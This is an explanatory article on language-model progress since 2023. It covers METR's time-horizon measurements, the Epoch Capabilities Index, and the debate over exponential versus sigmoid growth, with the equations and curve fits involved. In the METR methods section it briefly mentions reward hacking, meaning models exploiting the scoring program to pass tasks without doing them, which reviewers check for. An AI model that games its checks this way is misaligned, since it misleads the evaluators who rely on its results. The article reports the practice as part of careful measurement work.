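# Language model progress since 2023: exponential growth and the limits of generation and verification

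## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, made these models famous, and since 2023 they have improved quickly on most measures. Researchers disagree about how long this can continue. Some see steady exponential growth, and some see growth speeding up. Others expect progress to level off because of how the models learn, because somebody has to check their output, or because there may be things that a program cannot produce by predicting text.

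### Building and using a language model

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. To write, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, often for thousands of rounds. Training uses text that already exists, so the training program can compare each guess with the token that really came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the true token gets a little more probability the next time. The standard measure of error is the loss:

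L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

The loss L is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token in a text of N tokens. Perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Developers first run this process on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, to produce a base model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. Scaling laws, fitted formulas relating loss to a model's size, data and computing power, help developers estimate how much a larger run will reduce the loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist,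 Jakub Pachocki, describes the whole process in deliberately simple terms as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a predictor, and then applying other techniques to draw out abilities the predictor has already learned.

The most important of those techniques is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a verifier judges the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make whatever earned a good judgement more likely. The verifier may be a person who prefers one answer to another, or an automatic check, such as a set of tests that runs the model's code. With an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning can pull a model towards text that nobody has written before, as long as it passes the check, whereas pretraining pulls it towards text that already exists.

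OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. A chart of loss alone therefore cannot show how capable the finished models are.

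The o3 model is a reasoning model, meaning that its developers trained it to write out long working before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "a sugar cube". A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settles on the coffee bean. Writing out this working uses computing power when the model is used, which researchers call inference compute to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. Developers can get better answers from an existing model by letting it write for longer, without training a new one.

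An agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out (for example, by searching the web or running a program), and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the text now contains information from outside the model, including evidence of its own mistakes.

Language models have improved so much since 2023 that questions based on what they could do then are out of date. When ChatGPT appeared, models could not reliably write working software from a simple prompt or answer doctoral-level science questions. The research non-profit METR (2026) tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The newsletter Understanding AI reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for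 GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Later models have solved open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki describes the solutions arriving one after another in a single chat thread.

The source of the gains has also shifted. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to the stages after pretraining, and says pretraining has since begun to improve again. As of December 2026, there is little doubt that language models can do expert work, but it is unclear how much of it they will come to do, and how soon.

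### Four shapes of growth

Suppose that a measure of ability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one time step. Its later values depend on the kind of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount at every step. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, so its doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor rises (by a tenth per step in the table below) and the doubling time shrinks. A sigmoid, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, which the table sets at 1,000.

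| Step | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 28 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 267 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 3,692 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 74,640 | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | about 2.2 million | 804 |

For the first six steps the exponential and the sigmoid are nearly the same curve, and the equation for the sigmoid shows why. If h is the height of the curve, K its ceiling and r its initial growth rate, then

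dh/dt = r · h · (1 − h/K)

While h is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly that of an exponential. In the table, the sigmoid is below the exponential by about 1.5% at step 4, 6% at step 6 and a fifth at step 8. At around step 10, it reaches half its ceiling and is half the height of the exponential. This is the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten.

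In its January 2026 revision, METR put the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 2.3 times the central estimate. A single measurement that uncertain could not distinguish the two curves even at the inflection point, where they differ by a factor of two, though a run of several would do better. The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. Raising it from 1,000 to a million increases the sigmoid's value at step 6 only from 60 to 64.

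Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than the curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, in which total cases grow exponentially while almost everyone can still catch the disease, then level off as fewer people are left to infect. A forecaster who knows the size of the population can estimate the limit in advance. Airspeed records are a messier case. Three or four generations of engine each improved, reached their limits and gave way to the next, until the record stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Several sigmoids stacked in this way can look like one long exponential. Whether language models are in such a stack depends on what drives each part of their progress, which the overall curve doesn't show.

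### Three things that "bounded" can mean

People who say AI progress is bounded may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The first is a ceiling on ability, a level that models of some kind will never pass, however much time and money go into them. The *International AI Safety Report* offers a historical parallel in passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Reaching the end of a measuring scale can look like hitting such a ceiling. Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is never wholly predictable, and nobody knows where the floor lies. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to look slower near that floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. Similarly, once every model scores 100% on a test, the test can't show whether they are still improving.

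A limit on the rate of improvement is a weaker claim, because it only rules out reaching a given level of ability before a certain time. Money, chips, energy and the duration of experiments could all impose such a limit. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence runs to December 2025, estimates that computing power in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, and that a leading run costs about $500 million and the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back. The *Report* calls this a potential ceiling, but it describes a speed limit, since computing power would grow more slowly and better algorithms would still add to ability. The difference is large for anyone making plans, because a speed limit only delays what a ceiling would prevent altogether.

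Developers can also choose to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Finally, there may be a limit on how much of the models' ability gets used, even if the ability itself has no limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and the training of doctors.

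Evidence of unused ability can be ambiguous, though. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that people extrapolate from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google find in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap could mean that models have ability that goes unused, or equally that they lack some abilities that real work requires and the benchmarks never measured.

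### The main positions

The steady-exponential view rests mainly on METR's time horizons. METR's original data set showed them doubling smoothly about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, though METR adds that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a policy explainer by foxphilip, extends the trend to project that in 2028 models would manage tasks that take a person a week, in 2029 a month, and in 2031 a full year. People who hold this view need not believe that the growth will last forever, but they think nobody has yet given a good reason to expect it to slow at any particular date.

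Others believe that progress is already faster than the old trend. foxphilip also notes a doubling time of around 3.5 months since reasoning models arrived in 2024. The strongest recent support is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributes most of this acceleration to the use of AI in research. Pachocki also sees a steep acceleration at OpenAI in 2026, but attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Acceleration need not mean a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam expects very rapid progress but estimates that the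 loop in which AI improves AI is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) states the plateau position most explicitly. The University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found an inflection point in June 2025, before they wrote the paper. They present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say they are not making a rigorous forecast. Constantin (2026) reported in November that Stanford University's AI100 study also describes scaling as reaching its limits (*Stanford AI100 report*). Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, thinks progress could suddenly hit a wall but considers this unlikely (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*).

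A fourth group argues that if reinforcement learning needs a verifier, models should improve fastest where checking is easy and reliable. Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told the podcaster Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that the method could reach expert performance "given the right feedback loop", but saw conclusive proof only in mathematics and competitive programming. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a related caution from METR about its Anthropic estimate: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain. Another version of this position is that models may produce work faster than people can check it. This would limit how much of the work gets used, and perhaps the pace of research, even if the models kept improving.

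The last position is that next-token prediction itself limits how capable language models can become, because a system that learns to continue text will lack something that other kinds of intelligence have. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known doubter of language models. As Landymore recounts, he holds that truly advanced AI will need an entirely new kind of "world" model that learns from physical data and not from language alone. On this view, language models could keep improving for years without ever becoming truly advanced AI.

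## How capability is measured over time

The apparent shape of AI progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Progress looks exponential on METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in minutes or hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score and shows progress much closer to a straight line. These results conflict less than they seem to, because both scales use almost the same equation.

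### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 228 tasks in the current version, made up of 66 tiny steps in software work (some take a person about a second), 157 self-contained jobs from the HCAST collection, and 5 machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

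METR times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR relies on an expert's estimate for tasks with no usable human timing, which make up 29% of the suite according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The people METR hires are new to each task, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would be faster.

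To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this setup on a small separate set of tasks, and then does six independent runs on every task in the suite. Reviewers check the results for reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring program to pass a task without doing it.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the predicted probability p that a model passes it is

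p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The equation has two unknowns for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. A program searches for the h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line, in which the log of the odds of success falls steadily with the log of task length:

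ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

The length at which a model succeeds with any other probability follows by rearranging. For 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, put the 50% horizon at 289 minutes and the 80% horizon at only 27. Those two numbers are enough to recover the slope:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

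A 16-hour task is 960 minutes long, or 3.32 times the horizon. Raising 3.32 to the power 0.585 gives about 2.02, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.02), or about a third. With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third, so the model has a fair chance of completing tasks much longer than its horizon and a real chance of failing much shorter ones. The formula gives a 20% horizon of nearly 52 hours, but this is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

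A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, but repeated runs on any one task of that length usually end the same way. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model passed about a third of the tasks of similar length on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, whereas the fitted probabilities predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Task length alone therefore leaves much of the difference in results unexplained, and running the model again will often not help.

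The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. Thomas Kwa reports in METR (2026) that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Success rates can also be lower on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

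### How far the number can move

METR estimates the uncertainty in each horizon by recomputing it many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. The first estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

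The main problem is a shortage of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, which produced an odd result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

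Version 1.1, released in January 2026, increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. The new suite also shifted the measured horizons of unchanged models. METR raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, and lowered an early GPT-4 version's from 8.5 to 3.6. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

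Choices in the analysis matter more for models near the end of the suite, because few harder tasks remain to pin down the curve. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon as of March 2026:

| How METR calculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Tasks with published solutions left out | 7 h 11 min |
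| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Correction for errors, and published tasks left out | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon fell even though METR improved its record by editing out failures on very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fit has to become shallower to accommodate the failure. A shallower curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. Without the short failures, the curve steepened and crossed at a shorter one, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

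The change in Opus 4.6's result when the published tasks are left out raises the suspicion that the model had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The RE-Bench problems account for most of the difference, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of optimisation task, and that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. The correction for errors in task lengths is even less certain, and METR could not rule out that the right adjustment was zero or a cut of 60%.

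The 80% horizon is also less reliable than it looks because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR cannot fit its top and bottom separately. A model that begins to pass some very hard tasks may get a shallower curve and therefore a lower 80% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) claims that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Moss averages over differences in difficulty among tasks that take people the same amount of time, and a statistician who works with METR replied that this was the right approach.

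Other objections concern the human completion times. A task contributor pointed out in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that people could drop tasks when they were making no progress, and that METR mostly cut them off at eight hours. An average of the successful attempts leaves out the people who would have needed longest. METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length, though Kwa accepts that counting the failures would increase the measured lengths.

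In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR has overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart shifts up without changing its slope.

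An error that grows with task length would bias the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa relays a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. Still, the growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon, and Kwa says the long-run slope was always more important to estimate.

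### Running out of tasks

METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Estimating this requires the model to fail enough tasks. Once a model passes most of the hardest ones, the data can still show that its horizon is at least several hours, but give almost no upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

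Within weeks of releasing the enlarged suite, METR described it as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the work of creating the tasks. Measuring greater reliability also takes many tasks. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

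More money would not solve every problem with benchmarks, because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they do so extensively. Kwa argues that a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overestimate success in real work unless METR can build more realistic tasks than developers have built for training, which is hard.

METR published its next large update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite,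 along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These additions broaden the picture but make a single time horizon harder to interpret, because a long task with a clear finish and a short one that needs good taste may be difficult for different reasons.

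### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any one benchmark distinguishes well between models only in the middle of its range, so its score is a poor measure of progress over several years. Epoch joins many benchmarks together using item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners developed to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. The basic equation gives the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b:

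score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. None of these is known in advance, so the software estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the table of scores.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place all the benchmarks on one scale. Suppose that a equals 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark, and that an old model scores 50% on the easy one. Its ability then equals that benchmark's difficulty, and both can be set to 0. A newer model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability at 3, but only 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 4. If the newest model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 1 unit higher, at 5.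 The method thus places the newest model 5 units above the old one, even though the two share no benchmark.

The scale's zero point and unit size are set by convention, so a model that scores 150 is not 50% more capable than one that scores 100, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C.

METR's formula for the time horizon is Epoch's formula for its index, with ln h in place of ability and ln t in place of difficulty. One difference is that METR measures each task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, while Epoch infers it from which models succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, leaving out an external measure of difficulty lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

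If ability is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon, a constant yearly gain in ability multiplies the horizon by a roughly constant factor each year, so a straight line on the ability index corresponds to an exponential in the time horizon. For example, if 5 index points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, a steady gain of 15 points a year would mean three doublings, or an eightfold increase, every year. Almost the same data can therefore look like modest linear progress on the index and explosive growth in the time horizon.

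The correspondence is only rough, since the index covers many kinds of test and METR's suite is mostly software. It also depends on METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nobody had properly checked this assumption until recently.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using METR's data on all 228 tasks. In METR's equation, difficulty follows a straight line against log time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall, and used the same curve for every model. In the fuller of their two versions, each task also has its own difficulty, so tasks of the same length can differ.

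The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, models found a task that takes a person half an hour hardly more difficult than one that takes two or three minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, but it would need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both jumps are tenfold, so they have the same height on METR's chart.

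To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions beat a simplified form of METR's method on all 12 scores. The simplified form gives every model the same slope, and METR had already found that it predicted better than its standard method. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models, so the result changes estimates for 2023 and 2024 far more than recent ones.

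Nguyen and Fithian's correction leaves the exponential trend in place, and they say that they do not challenge it. Their method also gives each model a general ability score that is not converted into minutes. After simple rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The corrected horizons match them less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its task suite than of the length of task a model can do, even though its axis is in minutes.

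Extending the scale to tasks of a week or a month is riskier, because they may not follow the pattern of shorter ones. If difficulty again barely rises with task length beyond 30 hours, time horizons could increase sharply with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, large improvements would barely change time horizons, and people would probably say that progress had stalled.

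### What remains of the word "exponential"

Some critics doubt that any available scale measures capability in equal units. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, has a similar problem. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is far larger than the difference between corundum and topaz. The scale gives the correct order but isn't a reliable measure of the differences. On this view, AI measurements also only rank systems, so it makes no sense to ask whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

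The objection to the index seems hard to avoid for anyone who looks at how Epoch obtains the distances.

The distances come from the logistic curve that Epoch assumes. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and keep nearly the same ranking while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. People also design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did, Epoch can distinguish this from faster progress only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shape. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the index and the time horizon both began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. This may not be independent confirmation, because the shift from simpler tests to longer, multi-step ones may have distorted both scales in the same way.

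The time horizon is easier to defend, since an hour is a real unit with a real zero. But it counts hours of human labour, which are an odd measure of ability. The time people need tends to multiply as problems get harder, so a model that improved by equal steps in difficulty would show exponential growth in hours. METR put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January 2026 and Opus 4.6 at 719 in March. Treating minutes as units of capability therefore has the awkward implication that a single new version added more capability than the whole previous history of computing.

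That arithmetic proves less than it appears to. Any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole past, and people accept this when the quantity is a company's revenue. The conclusion seems absurd here because people feel that Opus 4.6 was not so great a leap, but that feeling is also a judgement about the distance between models' capabilities. It is probably right, since people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a unit. But it doesn't provide an alternative scale, and it can't show that capability is growing linearly.

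METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks at which models succeed half the time. Kwa describes it as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people, and says that doubling it does not double the degree of automation. METR can show that the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially without claiming that capability itself has. Because task length is measured in hours, researchers can test which curve best describes its growth even if capability has no unit.

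The choice of metric also does not affect predictions about particular tasks, such as whether and when models will complete a month-long software project. It does affect whether progress appears to plateau, because a success rate has to flatten as it approaches 100%, while a time horizon calculated from the same results can keep rising.

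## Which growth curve fits the measurements

To estimate how fast time horizons are growing, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this chart represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. This method produces a doubling time even when the points follow a curve, so other researchers have tried fitting curves that steepen or flatten.

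### Doubling times from three starting dates

METR's January 2026 revision gave doubling times for three starting dates, on both the old and new tasks. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which METR did not give for the trend since 2024.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
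| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Each later starting date gives faster growth, so a single exponential describes the whole period poorly. If growth were steadily exponential, changing the starting date would not change the estimated growth rate beyond noise. The 196-day figure averages slower early growth with faster recent growth, while the 89-day figure uses only two years of models.

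The choice of tasks can also affect the measured growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old tasks and 91 times as long on the new ones. The ratio rose because GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 while Opus 4.5's rose slightly. The release dates stayed the same, so the line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

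The evidence for a speed-up therefore depends partly on the new tasks. With them, the interval for the trend since 2023 ends at 161 days, and the interval for the trend since 2019 begins at 162 days. With the old tasks, the two intervals overlap widely. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times change doubling times by less than 10%, but this finding doesn't cover a change of tasks or starting date.

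Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024), which Lee puts at 40 minutes. With Nguyen and Fithian's correction, a trend that starts in 2023 would include a burst of growth that may not recur on longer tasks.

One new model can't show which growth rate is right. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. A doubling time of 196 days would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours, 131 days would give 8 hours, and 89 days would give nearly 10. METR measured 12 hours, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contains all three predictions.

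### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues released their case for a plateau on February 9, 2026. It later became a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning under a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

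h = γ / (1 + e^−(a·d + b))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and a and b set the steepness and position. A program searched for the values that minimized the average squared error in minutes. The best curve had its inflection on June 6, 2025. Its typical error (the square root of that average) was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

The comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters where the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise the same quantity they then used to compare the curves, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

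Fitting raw minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the curve. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero would be off by only 5.4 minutes, which counts about as much as a 3% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model.

The five models from 2025 largely determine the curve. Their horizons rose from 56 to 173 minutes in nine months, in an almost straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid. A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025 and a slope matching those five models would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 12 seconds.

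METR's horizon estimates are least certain for the newest models, so precision is no reason to give those models more weight in the fit. METR's interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, which is a good reason to fit the curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

The inflection date also implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. At the inflection, the exponent in the equation is zero and e^0 is 1, so the curve's height is γ/2, half its ceiling. June 6 falls between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109. If the curve passes between those two values on that date, its ceiling is between 188 and 218 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours.

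The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out. Opus 4.5 alone did not refute the ceiling, because even METR's revised interval for the model, from under 3 hours to about 12, contains the ceiling.

Opus 4.6's result refuted the paper's ceiling. METR added the model to its chart on February 20, eleven days after the date on the paper, and the lower bound of its interval is 5.3 hours. The new tasks had raised o3's horizon by 29%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it between 4 and 4.7 hours, still below that bound. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, presumably had a horizon near or beyond 16 hours, which is the limit of reliable measurement and more than four times the original ceiling.

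So the inflection point was not in June 2025. Ge and colleagues' more modest claim, that METR's data could not rule out a plateau, does not depend on that date.

### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues offer a second model that avoids some of these problems. It treats a reasoning model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = c · base(d) · (1 + g · reasoning(d))

Here base(d) and reasoning(d) are sigmoid functions of the release date d, and c and g are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The idea is that a technology improves fastest when it is new. Scaling up the base models drove the early growth until its cost became limiting, just as reasoning training began to drive growth instead. The two terms multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

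This time they fitted the curve directly to the models' passes and failures on tasks, so the newest models, with their large numbers of minutes, didn't dominate the fit. They put the base part's inflection at November 21, 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning part's inflection at June 6, 2026.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model that multiplies several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, it keeps growing, but more slowly each time another component levels off. After the last inflection, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

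The theorem is correct but can't show that AI is heading for a plateau. It assumes that every component has a ceiling and that no new components are added, which already guarantees a plateau.

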